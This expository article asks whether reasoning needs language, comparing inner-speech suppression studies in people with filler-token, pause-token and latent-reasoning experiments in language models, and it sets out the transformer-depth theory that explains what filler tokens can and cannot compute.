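Bek, Blades, Siegal and Varley (2010) found that people with severe aphasia could also combine the shape of a room with a landmark. This is hard to explain if combining them depends on being able to form a phrase like "left of the blue wall". Language might still help people to notice or remember the wall.

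### Knowing what someone else believes

Researchers also disagree about whether people need language to reason about false beliefs. If someone puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and another person moves it to a box, the first person should look for it in the basket. To predict this, an observer has to keep the first person's belief separate from where the ball actually is. Children's success at such problems is closely related to their language skills, but that does not show that adults use language each time they solve one.

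Newton and de Villiers (2007) showed adults silent videos in which a character had a true or false belief about where an object was, and asked them to choose the correct ending. People who were shadowing speech did badly on the false-belief videos but not on the true-belief ones. People who were tapping out a rhythm they heard did well on both. The true-belief results show that shadowing did not stop people from following the story. However, these videos are an incomplete control, because someone can choose the correct ending by knowing where the object is, without considering anyone's beliefs.

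Dungan and Saxe (2012) suspected that the rhythm task had been too easy. They chose a verbal and a non-verbal second task that affected spatial working memory equally, since people may use it to keep track of where objects are. With these better-matched tasks, the selective effect disappeared, and people reasoned about false beliefs equally well during both.

The original argument depended on shadowing impairing performance when the non-verbal task did not, and the better-matched experiment does not support that argument. Language may still play a part in the process, since the non-verbal task may have interfered with a different way of solving the problem. Neither result provides much evidence about simple repetition, which is less demanding than shadowing.

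### Drawing conclusions

One might expect people to talk to themselves most when they reason from one statement to another. Toms, Morris and Ward (1993) tested this with conditional arguments. An easy one is "If the letter is A, the number is 4. The letter is A. So the number is 4." A harder one starts with the same rule but adds that the number is not 4, so the letter is not A.

Simple repetition had little effect on how well people reasoned. They did worse when they had to remember the digits they were repeating, especially on the harder form of argument. This suggests that the reasoning depended more on general working memory than on inner speech. It may have helped that the arguments were short, because a person can look back at two written statements, as Furst and Hitch's students could look back at the numbers.

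Rao and Baddeley (2013) used Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete a grid of abstract figures by working out how the figures change across the rows and columns. People solved the puzzles undisturbed, while repeating something simple, or while counting backward. Repeating and counting had little effect on how many puzzles people solved. They mainly slowed people down, and counting backward did so more than repetition. Under strict time limits, the same delays might have led to errors.

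These results fit the conclusion in *Verbal interference paradigms* that there is less evidence for inner speech in reasoning about things that are hard to name. They do not rule out a role for language in reasoning generally. The work on speech planning suggests that suppression probably affects the sounds of words more than the ideas behind them, and people may not need to rehearse sounds to reason through a two-line argument. A long argument with several intermediate conclusions would be a harder test because people would have to remember those conclusions, just as a sum is harder when they have to remember a subtotal than when the numbers are in view.

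### When repeating a word improves performance

Suppression can also help. Brandimonte, Hitch and Bishop (1992) had people memorize simple drawings and later remove part of each one in their imagination to reveal a different object. A wrapped sweet with one twisted end removed, for instance, looks like a fish. People did better at this if they had repeated a word while memorizing the drawings.

The benefit appeared for drawings that were easy to name. People who name a drawing "sweet" may remember the name and lose some detail of its shape, which they need for the second part of the task. If they are busy repeating a word, they have to rely on the picture. With drawings that were hard to name, people were not tempted to rely on a name, and suppression did not improve performance.

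Distraction cannot easily explain this improvement, because a second task that merely used up attention should have made the drawings harder to memorize. The improvement is therefore good evidence that suppression interfered with naming. It also shows that people use inner speech even when it does not help them, so showing that someone talks to themselves during a task does not show that they benefit from it.

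An average score across different problems can hide the effects of blocking inner speech. If words help a person on half of a test and hinder them on the other half, suppression could affect almost every answer without changing the total score.

### Using words without needing them

Suppression tests what happens when people suddenly lose a method they are used to. Someone who always says "plus, minus, plus, minus" may do badly without it during a ten-minute experiment. With practice, they might do just as well by tapping two fingers in turn or picturing the two signs. A selective effect shows that people were using inner speech, but not that they needed it to do the task.

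People with severe aphasia help test that second question because some have lost almost all ability to produce or understand language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review evidence that such people can still do arithmetic, solve logical problems and reason about what others are thinking. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which language areas respond very little when healthy people do many of these tasks. They argue that language mainly serves communication and that thinking does not require it.

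Studies of people with language impairments agree with the better-controlled interference experiments on false beliefs and finding a corner. On arithmetic, the two kinds of evidence seem to conflict. Varley and colleagues (2005) found that three men with severe grammar difficulties could still calculate and solve problems with brackets, but suppression doubled the errors of Furst and Hitch's students. The tasks were different, though. A person who can see a written calculation does not have to rehearse it, and suppression did no measurable harm to healthy students who could see theirs. The results are compatible if people use inner speech to remember numbers rather than to calculate with them.

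Aphasia can also remove grammar and the meanings of words, which suppression probably leaves largely intact. But people with aphasia have often had months or years to find other methods, while someone in a suppression experiment has minutes. Some people with aphasia may also retain more inner speech than they can express. The evidence from aphasia is mixed. Baldo and colleagues (2005) found that stroke patients with worse language also tended to do worse on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. These patients may have needed words to keep track of the rule, or larger strokes may have damaged both language and other abilities.

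Some people without brain damage report little or no inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared 46 adults who reported low levels of inner speech with 47 who reported high levels. The first group did worse at remembering lists of words and judging whether the names of pictures rhymed. Both tasks depend on the sounds of words, so these results suggest that the reports reflect real differences in inner speech.

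People with little inner speech did as well as people with more of it at switching between addition and subtraction. This task provides some of the best evidence for a selective effect of suppression, and a visible plus or minus sign removes much of this effect. The most likely explanation is that people with more inner speech use it to keep their place, while people with little of it use something else. If so, repeating "the" would block a method that the second group doesn't rely on. If a study includes many such people without identifying them, its average will understate how much inner speech helps the others.

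Some people in the low group, who report little inner speech, may have an abbreviated form that they do not recognize as speech. It may be enough for remembering "plus" or "minus" but not for holding five words in order. Testing both groups on the same lists with suppression and with a matched non-verbal task, each with and without signs, could help show whether the low group uses abbreviated speech or another method. If they use another method, suppression should do little harm to their performance even when there are no signs.

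## What happens to accuracy when reasoning is replaced by filler tokens

Some recent language models answer more accurately after a row of dots than immediately after the question, without having been trained to use the dots. Researchers who looked for this effect in 2023 found little sign of it. Since December 2025, studies have found it in several models, with gains ranging from a few percentage points to about 30. The same model can improve a lot on one kind of problem and not at all on another, and some fillers lower accuracy.

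### One problem, three prompts

One task Brauer and colleagues used is a small system of equations with nonsense variable names. In one example, bec is 50, cad is twice bec minus 21, and the question asks for twice cad minus 29. Other variables, such as aba = 93, are irrelevant. The model has to work out that cad is 79 before it can reach the answer, 129. The three conditions differ in what comes between the question and the word "Answer:". The written steps below are an illustration.

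| Condition | Text between the question and "Answer:" |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer | none |
| Filler | . . . . . . . . . . |
| Written reasoning | cad = 2 × 50 − 21 = 79. 2 × 79 − 29 = 129. |

In the first two conditions, the instructions also tell the model to give only a number, with no explanation.

Researchers can prefill the model's reply with filler, so that the model continues as if it had written the filler itself. If they also prefill the word "Answer:", the model has no opportunity to write any reasoning first. They can instead ask the model to write the filler, which is closer to how it produces a chain of thought, but it may not comply. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed the format in 71% of Brauer and colleagues' 1,300 attempts. It skipped the filler in 21%, wrote the wrong number of dots in 7%, and reasoned in words in 1%. When it followed the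 format, it solved 28.7% of the systems of equations without filler, 39.2% after writing 25 dots, and 45.8% after writing 25 counting tokens.

Accuracy seems to depend little on whether the filler is prefilled or written by the model itself. Baherwani and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 multiply four-digit numbers, with the word "pause" repeated as filler. It got 71.8% right when it answered immediately, 80.7% with prefilled filler and 82.0% when it wrote the filler itself. The difference between the last two scores is too small to show that either condition is better.

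Most of Baherwani and colleagues' prompts begin with ten solved examples, compared with Brauer and colleagues' five. The examples show the model what kind of reply to give, which can affect accuracy far more than filler does. Without filler, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B got none of the four-digit multiplications right when given no examples and 90.6% right when given ten. A gain in accuracy can therefore be attributed to filler only if the prompts with and without it contain the same number of examples.

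Brauer and colleagues argue that the examples can't be producing the gain, because the examples have the same structure in every condition while the gain changes with the type, length and position of the filler. Baherwani and colleagues also checked whether telling Opus 4.5 about the filler affected its results. Its multiplication accuracy was essentially the same when the instructions didn't mention the filler (80.8%) as when they did (80.7%).

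### The early tests

Lanham and colleagues credit Wei and colleagues (2022) with the early suggestion that a chain of thought might help through its extra tokens. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested this idea on an Anthropic chat model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), using eight multiple-choice tests, mostly of science, general knowledge and reasoning. Adding dots did not raise accuracy on any of the tests, and it lowered accuracy slightly on some, including TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

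Written reasoning improved accuracy by much on only one of the eight tests. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, while dots added nothing. On the other seven tests, it changed accuracy by about 5 points or less, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, it lowered accuracy from 71% to 66%. Where words barely help, replacing them with dots cannot show why they help. The result is therefore good evidence that this model could not use dots to solve algebra problems, but weak evidence about anything else.

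The model may also have been at a disadvantage. Lanham and colleagues suggest that long rows of dots were unlike anything in its training, and their prompt had no solved examples to show that an answer could follow such a row.

Pfau and colleagues report that the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 also did no better with filler than when they answered directly. They warned against generalizing from this, because they could not tell whether models of this design are unable to use filler at all or might learn to use it at a larger scale.

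### What changed in December 2025

Greenblatt's tests in December 2025 showed that some newer models can use filler without special training. In addition to the 6-point gain for Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics, Brauer and colleagues cite his results for Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's gain was especially large on questions that require three facts, each needed to find the next. Its accuracy on these rose from 18% without filler to 34% with 300 counting tokens.

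Greenblatt also found that repeating the question improves accuracy. Unlike filler in the strict sense, a repeated question carries information about the problem, but it adds no reasoning steps.

Greenblatt's models were all commercial ones, which outside researchers can question but not inspect. Brauer and colleagues looked for the same effect in models that anyone can download, mainly DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used four kinds of problem:

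- adding a number to a fact, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93
- adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon
- finding a letter in a name the model has to recall, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana
- solving a system of equations like the one above.

| Problem | Model | Immediate | With filler | Filler gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% | 18 points |
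| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% | 3.0 points |
| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% | 8.3 points |
| Two facts | Kimi K2.5 | 39% | 48% | 9 points |
| Letter in a name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% | 9 points |
| Letter in a name | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% | 6 points |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% | 29.9 points |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% | 18.0 points |
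| System of equations | Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 46% | 15 points |

Kimi K2 was tested on an easier version of the equations, so its scores on them are not comparable with DeepSeek's. The Kimi K2.5 rows use whichever filler worked best, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would for a filler chosen in advance. Selecting the best filler can't explain DeepSeek's improvement on the equations, because filler of every length clearly helped.

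DeepSeek's gain from filler on the equations is ten times its gain on adding two facts, even though its lower immediate score on the two-fact problems left more room to improve. The prompt gives all the numbers needed for the equations, but in the two-fact problems the model has to recall both numbers before it can add them. The need for recall doesn't explain the small gain by itself, since filler helped a lot when the model had to recall one fact and add a number to it.

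Filler changed many more of DeepSeek's answers on two-fact questions than the small overall gain suggests. It turned about 9% of answers from wrong to right (135 of 1,500 with counting filler). Since the net gain was only about 3 points, it must also have turned roughly 6% from right to wrong.

On one-fact addition, DeepSeek's accuracy rose with longer filler, levelled off between 100 and 500 dots, numbers or letters, and declined when the filler became very long. Filler before the question had no effect, because a model reads from left to right and cannot work on a question it has not yet read. Baherwani and colleagues found a similar result with Opus 4.5, where "pause" tokens raised multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points when placed after the question and by 1.6 points when placed before it.

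Not every large open model benefited. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on finding letters, from 43% to 47%, but not on addition.

### Thirteen models on the same problems

Baherwani and colleagues tested more models with a single filler, the numbers from 1 to 100. One task was four-digit multiplication. The other, following Greenblatt's design, was arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, such as ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, where % means the remainder after division. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with ten solved examples in the prompt. Asterisks mark the three models whose replies the researchers could not prefill.

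| Model | Arithmetic, immediate | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, immediate | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
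| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 31.5 | 35.8 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

With 1,000 problems per condition, two scores in this table can differ by up to about 4 points by chance, or somewhat less because both conditions used the same problems. The paper describes its margins of error as 95% intervals, but most are only about half that wide, matching a single standard error. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and the two Qwen models show no clear gain on either task.

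Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gained about 9 to 11 points on arithmetic, but none of the seven downloadable models in the lower part of the table clearly gained anything. Several of those seven did improve at multiplication, so they can use filler. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model needs some ability at a task before filler can help. That may explain the results for models that solved only a tenth of the arithmetic problems, but not why DeepSeek V3.2 gained nothing when Sonnet 4.5, which started slightly behind it, gained almost 9 points.

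Both studies tested Kimi K2.5. Filler raised its score on systems of equations from 31% to 46%, but left its score on nested arithmetic at about 23%. In both tasks the prompt gives all the numbers. The comparison is rough because the studies used different prompts and fillers. But the nested problems also require more steps that depend on one another, and filler may not help much with those.

GPT-5.5 answered 99.8% of the arithmetic problems correctly without filler or visible reasoning, so these problems can no longer be used to test whether either would help it.

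### Why the largest gain is the least certain

The largest gain in the table, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is also one of the least reliable. Anthropic does not allow users to prefill this model's replies, so it could reason in words before answering. When Baherwani and colleagues asked it to write counting filler, it reasoned in words in about 90% of its outputs. They discarded those outputs, so the score of 91.7% is based on about one answer in ten.

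The discarded problems were probably harder than average, because a model is more likely to break the rule and start reasoning when a problem is hard. Discarding them raised Opus 4.5's score by about 10 points. When it was free to reason, it did so in 61.1% of outputs and scored 67.4% on the rest. When the researchers prevented reasoning by prefilling "Answer:", it scored between 57% and 58%.

In another setup, Opus 4.6 reasoned in 68.2% of its outputs and scored 80.8% on the others, again about 10 points lower. So some of its 30-point gain probably comes from the choice of problems, but how much is unknown. The paper's abstract omits this result and gives 13 points as the largest improvement. The 7-point gain for Opus 4.6 on multiplication looks more reliable. The margins of error there are about what 1,000 answers would give, which suggests that the researchers discarded few answers.

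### The choice of filler

If filler helped only by providing extra positions, any filler of the same length should work equally well. In some tests this is nearly true. Brauer and colleagues got similar gains on one-fact addition from dots, numbers in order and the alphabet. Scrambled numbers or letters did about 10 points worse, but still better than an immediate answer. They conclude that the specific content of the filler does not matter as long as it isn't disruptive.

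Baherwani and colleagues tested 17 fillers and found that the effect depended on the model, the task and the filler. The fillers included number sequences, lists of animals and fruits, the NATO spelling alphabet and strings of random characters, all adjusted to about the same number of tokens. Almost every filler helped Opus 4.5 and none hurt it. Counting helped most, while random tokens improved its arithmetic but not its multiplication. All 17 fillers helped Qwen3-235B count the variables in a short piece of code, but none helped it with arithmetic, and the effect on multiplication depended on the filler.

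The effects of filler tokens also depended on the number of solved examples. Random numbers and digits of pi lowered Qwen3-235B's multiplication accuracy without examples but were among the most helpful fillers with five or ten. Counting showed the opposite pattern. In one set of runs, it raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9% without examples and lowered it from 70.3% to 67.9% with ten.

This reversal is somewhat uncertain because most of the differences are small. In the same set of runs, the digits of pi gave 69.8% accuracy with ten examples, half a point below answering immediately, even though the paper lists them among the fillers that help in that condition. The broader pattern is better supported. In one comparison, 13 of the 17 fillers lowered accuracy when the prompt had no examples, and all 17 raised it when the prompt had two. Without examples, an unexplained list of numbers after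 a multiplication problem may be confusing.

The order of filler tokens also affects accuracy. On the variable-counting task, a list of animals helped Qwen3-235B more than the Fibonacci sequence did. Fifty tokens of animals followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the advantage of animals alone, but reversing the order lowered accuracy below that of Fibonacci numbers alone. The number of extra positions alone would not predict this difference, since both mixtures contained the same tokens.

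Qwen3.5-397B had the most extreme results. On multiplication with ten examples, it scored 90.6% without filler and about 92% after Fibonacci numbers or dots, but zero after a list of animals, fruits or NATO code words. The model could still multiply, but it wrote long answers instead of short ones, and these counted as wrong. When animals made up at least a quarter of the filler and Fibonacci numbers the rest, the outputs became so long that the server timed out.

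The animal list has a filler gain of −90.6 points in the subtraction used to analyze these experiments. The remaining gap would then be about 90 points even if written reasoning were no better than an immediate answer. Almost all of that gap would come from the model abandoning the format, and the gap would not be evidence that the model needed the words. Researchers can reduce the risk of misinterpreting such a gap by trying several fillers and checking what the model writes, as well as whether its answer is correct.

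A gain in accuracy with filler tokens does not prove that the model used them to work on the problem. Baherwani and colleagues point out that inserting tokens also changes the position of everything after them and how the model distributes its attention, so they do not attribute the gains to extra computation alone.

### Small models can gain too

Filler tokens can help small models too, although the contrast between the null results of 2023 and the gains since 2025 suggests that they help only large, recent ones. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, without solved examples and without training the models to use filler. The fillers were spaces, line breaks, tabs, periods, dashes and a special padding token. The smallest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, gained the most,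 up to 12.4 points, while the largest gained only a little.

Jang and colleagues suggest that filler gives small models capacity they lack. Their result fits with Lanham and colleagues' finding that dots did not help a much larger model on two of the same tests. It fits less well with the gains in Gemini and Claude, unless filler helps small models choose among four options for a different reason than it helps large models do arithmetic.

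The small models may have improved for reasons unrelated to reasoning. A model's answer was whichever of the letters A to D it gave the highest probability. A weak model may favor one letter whatever the question, and filler could change that preference without improving its reasoning. The 12.4-point gain is also the best result from many combinations of model, filler and length. With more than about 1,000 filler tokens, accuracy nearly always fell to between 20% and 30%, roughly the level of guessing.

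Jang and colleagues also tried filler on mathematics problems, but they supplied it alongside written solutions from the datasets. Those tests show whether filler adds anything to written solutions, but not whether it can replace them.

### How much is left for the words

Lanham and colleagues reported accuracy with written reasoning, but the two large studies of 2026 mainly compare filler with immediate answers, so the remaining gap between filler and written reasoning is unknown. Baherwani and colleagues say that the gains from filler are small compared with those from written reasoning, but they don't give a figure.

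Accuracy with written reasoning cannot exceed 100%, so if a model gets 61% right with filler, written reasoning can be at most 39 points more accurate than filler. Assuming 100% accuracy with written reasoning also gives the smallest share of the benefit of writing that filler could account for, because a lower score would make the total benefit smaller and filler's share of it larger.

| Model and problem | Immediate | With filler | Remaining gap, at most | Filler's share, at least |
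|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, systems of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | 39.0 points | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, multiplication | 71.8% | 81.8% | 18.2 points | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, nested arithmetic | 45.8% | 57.0% | 43.0 points | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3, two facts | 21.1% | 24.1% | 75.9 points | 4% |

On multiplication, filler tokens gave Opus 4.5 at least a third of the accuracy it could have gained from writing out its work. On systems of equations, they gave DeepSeek V3 at least two fifths. These shares are much larger than the early tests suggested. Lanham and colleagues' model gained 15 points on algebra from writing out its work, but none from dots.

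The last row is harder to interpret. Filler's share could be close to 4% if DeepSeek V3 can add almost any two atomic numbers once it writes them down, which seems likely because the sums are easy. Writing "74 + 6" would then raise the model's accuracy far more than dots would, even though the model often gets a similar sum right when it has to recall only one of the numbers.

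## What extra tokens can compute without words

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, let a language model do more calculations in parallel, so they can help when the steps of a problem don't depend on one another. Written reasoning lets the model do a longer series of calculations in which each needs the previous result, but filler does not. This difference comes from the design of the transformer, so it applies to new models as well as old ones.

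### More room at each layer, but no more layers

Suppose a model has 60 layers, and 100 dots separate the question from the word "Answer:". At each layer, a position can use what the layer below computed at that position and the ones before it. A result can therefore move from the question to the tenth dot, then to the fiftieth, then to the answer, but each move takes it up one layer, and it can't move again after layer 60. The next dot can't bring the result back to layer 1, because its input there is the same dot whatever the model has computed so far.

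Any path from the question to the answer therefore passes through at most 60 layers, no matter how many dots there are. The dots only add positions at each layer, where the model can work on several parts of the problem at once.

Written reasoning avoids this limit because each token the model chooses goes back in at layer 1, so another 60 layers can build on it.

| Between question and answer | Extra positions | Longest chain of dependent layer steps |
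|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60 |
| 100 dots | 100 | 60 |
| 100 tokens of written reasoning | 100 | about 6,000 |

In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) explain that a model with L layers can perform roughly M × L operations in sequence when it writes M tokens of reasoning, but only L when the M tokens are meaningless. M × L is a ceiling, since many words in an explanation only keep the sentence grammatical. Having the model write the filler itself, such as a row of dots, doesn't raise the limit of L, because each dot is the same whatever the question and so carries no result to the next step.

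The limit of 60 is less restrictive than it sounds, because some problems that people solve step by step can also be solved in parallel. To add 36 and 47, a person adds the units, gets 13, carries the 1 and then adds the tens. A machine could work out both possible tens digits while it adds the units, 7 without a carry and 8 with one, and then pick the 8. This takes more calculations but fewer steps in a row, and filler tokens provide room for the extra calculations.

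Filler can also help with steps that depend on one another, if the model can split up the work within each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 60-layer model needs six layers to do an addition at a single position but only three when it spreads the work over several filler tokens. It could then do 20 dependent additions instead of 10. This may partly explain why filler helps recent models solve systems of equations, where one value depends on another. Filler would stop helping once the steps no longer fit within the model's layers.

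### Adding every pair at once

Pfau and colleagues looked for a task where extra token positions would help and chose 3SUM. The model receives a list of items, each a string of digits, and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero. Addition works on each place separately and keeps only the last digit of each total, so 7 + 3 gives 0.

Take four two-digit items: A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13. One way to solve the problem is to add every pair and look for a third item that brings the total to 00.

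| Pair | Sum | Item needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70 | 30 | no |
| A and C | 27 | 83 | no |
| A and D | 18 | 92 | no |
| B and C | 97 | 13 | yes, D |
| B and D | 88 | 22 | yes, C |
| C and D | 35 | 75 | yes, B |

The answer is yes, because B, C and D add up to 00. Each row of the table can be computed independently, so a model with six dots can give one pair to each dot. In one layer, each dot adds its two items. In the next, it searches the list for an item that brings the total to 00. The position that gives the answer then checks whether any dot found one. A list of 12 items has 66 pairs, so it needs more dots but no more layers.

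Pfau and colleagues trained small models, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on 10 million examples. With six items in the list, the models learned the task with or without filler. With 12 items, they got 100% right with filler and 66% without, which the researchers describe as close to guessing. The models without filler had made five times as many passes through the training data, so too little training probably doesn't explain the gap.

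In a second task, the model had to count the pairs that add up to zero, but the researchers had shifted all the digits and revealed the shift only at the end of the list. The model can use the shift only at positions after the list, so it needs some there. It scored 78.7% when it answered immediately, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps, so filler provided about 90% of the benefit of writing. These are the best scores from five runs, and the filler repeated the list with dots in between, so it was not filler in the strict sense.

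### What the proofs say

Theorists have worked out more generally which problems extra positions can help with. They compare a transformer to a circuit, a network of simple gates that each output yes or no. The depth of a circuit is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through in a row, much like the number of layers in a model. The theorists then ask which problems a circuit can solve if its depth stays the same as the input gets longer. The number of gates may grow, but only as fast as some fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. Two classes of problems matter here:

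- AC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates.
- TC⁰ contains those they can solve when they also have gates that count, for example by checking whether at least half of their inputs are yes.

TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰ and includes, for instance, the problem of telling whether a row of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones, which AC⁰ does not. For the row 1, 0, 1, 1, four counting gates can check at the same time whether there are at least one, two, three and four ones. The results are yes, yes, yes and no. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, alternately adding and subtracting the results gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the number of ones is odd. A longer row needs more gates but no extra depth.

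Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ if given enough blank tokens (some fixed power of the input length). Earlier work had already ruled out problems outside TC⁰, so the new result is that these transformers can solve every problem inside it. The proof uses one blank token for each way of filling in the unknowns in a formula. For 3SUM, which has three unknown items, this would mean one blank token for every choice of three items, with the model checking one choice at each token.

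The proof makes three simplifying assumptions. Attention uses only the best-matching positions, averaging them if they tie, while attention in real models spreads over many positions. The precision of the model's numbers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Each layer can pick out part of its input before rescaling it.

In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) used ordinary attention and a model whose size grows slightly with the input. When precision grows as in the other proof, they also arrived at TC⁰. When precision is fixed, the model can solve everything in AC⁰ with pause tokens (their name for filler), but only part of that class without them.

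Of these results, only the last proves that a model can do more with filler than without it. It lets the designer freely choose new weights for every input length. Under a more realistic condition, London and Kanade needed even more pause tokens and had to compare models with the same number of layers. When precision grows with input length, they could not prove that a model without pause tokens is unable to compute everything in TC⁰, because theorists know too little about the limits of that class.

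It was therefore unclear how much the results depended on such details. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that most of them make no difference. What a model can solve with filler depends on the precision of its numbers and how many layers it has, but not on its width or the kind of attention it uses, as long as it has enough room to tell its positions apart.

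Written reasoning can probably solve some problems outside TC⁰. Pfau and colleagues name three: combining a long series of rearrangements, checking whether two points in a network are connected, and evaluating a nested logical formula. The first is like tracking a set of cups through many swaps. Earlier work reviewed by London and Kanade shows that a transformer with a long enough written chain can solve any problem in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Nearly all theorists believe that P is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

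The theorems don't predict how well a particular model will do on a particular test. They are about inputs that grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed, and a sum with five dependent steps may fit easily into 60 layers. They also allow far more filler than researchers normally use. For a 200-token question, filler equal to the square of the length would be 40,000 tokens, and the cube would be 8 million, whereas DeepSeek V3's gains levelled off at a few hundred. And a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them.

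### Teaching a model to use filler

In the early experiments, training often failed to produce models that could compute with filler tokens. When Pfau and colleagues trained their small model only on examples with dots, it got about 71% right on lists of 14 items, no better than without filler. The successful models were trained on a mixture in which half the examples had dots and half had the sums of the pairs written out. Training on the written sums taught the model a method it could also carry out across the dots.

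Another kind of written solution checked the first digit of three items and went on to the next digit only if the first gave zero. This is closer to how a person might work, but each check depends on the one before. In eight of nine runs, models trained on these solutions gained nothing from filler. The model in the ninth run did well, but it scored almost as well with only a tenth of the dots, so it seems to have made little use of them.

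London and Kanade had similar trouble with a two-layer model that had to tell whether a row of digits contained an odd number of ones. When they trained it only on the final answer, it never did better than chance. They then trained the model to output the results of the counting gates described above at the pause tokens. After this training, it could handle much longer rows than a model without pause tokens, whose accuracy had fallen to chance by 100 digits.

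The two models received different hints, though. A position in the middle of a row has no access to the digits after it, so the model without pause tokens learned from running totals (odd or even so far) instead of the counting results. A third model offers a fairer comparison. It had no pause tokens, but it received the counting hints, and every position had access to the whole row. It was nearly perfect up to 200 digits, and the model with pause tokens did better. Some of the benefit therefore came from positions having access to the whole row, and some from the extra positions that the pause tokens added.

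Goyal and colleagues tested pause tokens on ordinary language tasks. They trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on web text with pause tokens inserted at random places, making up a tenth of all tokens. They then trained each model further on nine tasks, with 10 or 50 pause tokens before the answer. The larger model improved on eight of the nine. The biggest gain was 18 points on SQuAD, where the model must find the answer to a question in a passage. On GSM8k, a set of school math problems, its score rose from 7.5% to 8.5%.

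This pattern is consistent with pause tokens adding width. A model can search several parts of a passage at once, whereas the steps of a math problem often depend on one another. But a model that solves only 7.5% of the problems may be unable to do the necessary arithmetic at all, so the small gain on GSM8k is weak evidence about depth.

The benefit depended heavily on when pause tokens were introduced in training. When the larger model was trained with them only in the second stage, it gained less, on about five tasks, and got worse at GSM8k. Adding dots to a model that had never trained with pauses made no difference. Goyal and colleagues suggest that ordinary training makes models "quick", so they don't use a delay introduced later.

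The gains since December 2025 show that some large models can now use filler without special training. Pfau and colleagues had expected adding whole numbers to be too simple for large models to benefit from filler, yet some of the largest gains have come on arithmetic. The early difficulties therefore had more to do with small models and the training of that time than with transformers in general. The limit on depth still applies to the newer models, but the theorems don't explain why these models learned to use filler on their own.

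### Passing on a result without a word

Replacing written reasoning with filler removes both the words and the feedback from one step to the next. If a model does worse with dots than with words, it may have needed either. People who repeat "the" to block inner speech can presumably still pass a non-verbal result from one step to the next, so the two tests may not remove the same things.

A model can also feed intermediate results back into its computation without turning them into words. Merrill and Sabharwal studied looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times before answering. Filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel, while looping adds sequential steps. With enough filler tokens and a number of loops that grows with the logarithm of the input length (about 10 for 1,000 tokens), a looped transformer can work out whether two points in a network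 are connected. Theorists believe this is impossible with filler tokens alone.

A language model can also get feedback without words if it skips choosing a token. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) took the list of numbers from the model's last layer and fed it straight back in as the next input. They call this list a continuous thought and the method Coconut. Each thought requires a new pass through all the layers, so in a model with 60 layers, six thoughts and an answer could form a chain of up to 420 layer steps.

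They trained GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model, in stages. At first it learned from complete written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with continuous thoughts, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remained. For comparison, they trained other models through the same stages, but replaced the written steps with pause tokens or simply removed them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8k and on ProsQA, a logic test in which the model has to trace a path through a network of made-up categories.

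| Method | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, ordinary training | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Immediate answer, staged training | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Pause tokens, ordinary training | 16.4 | 75.9 |
| Pause tokens, staged training | 24.1 | 96.6 |
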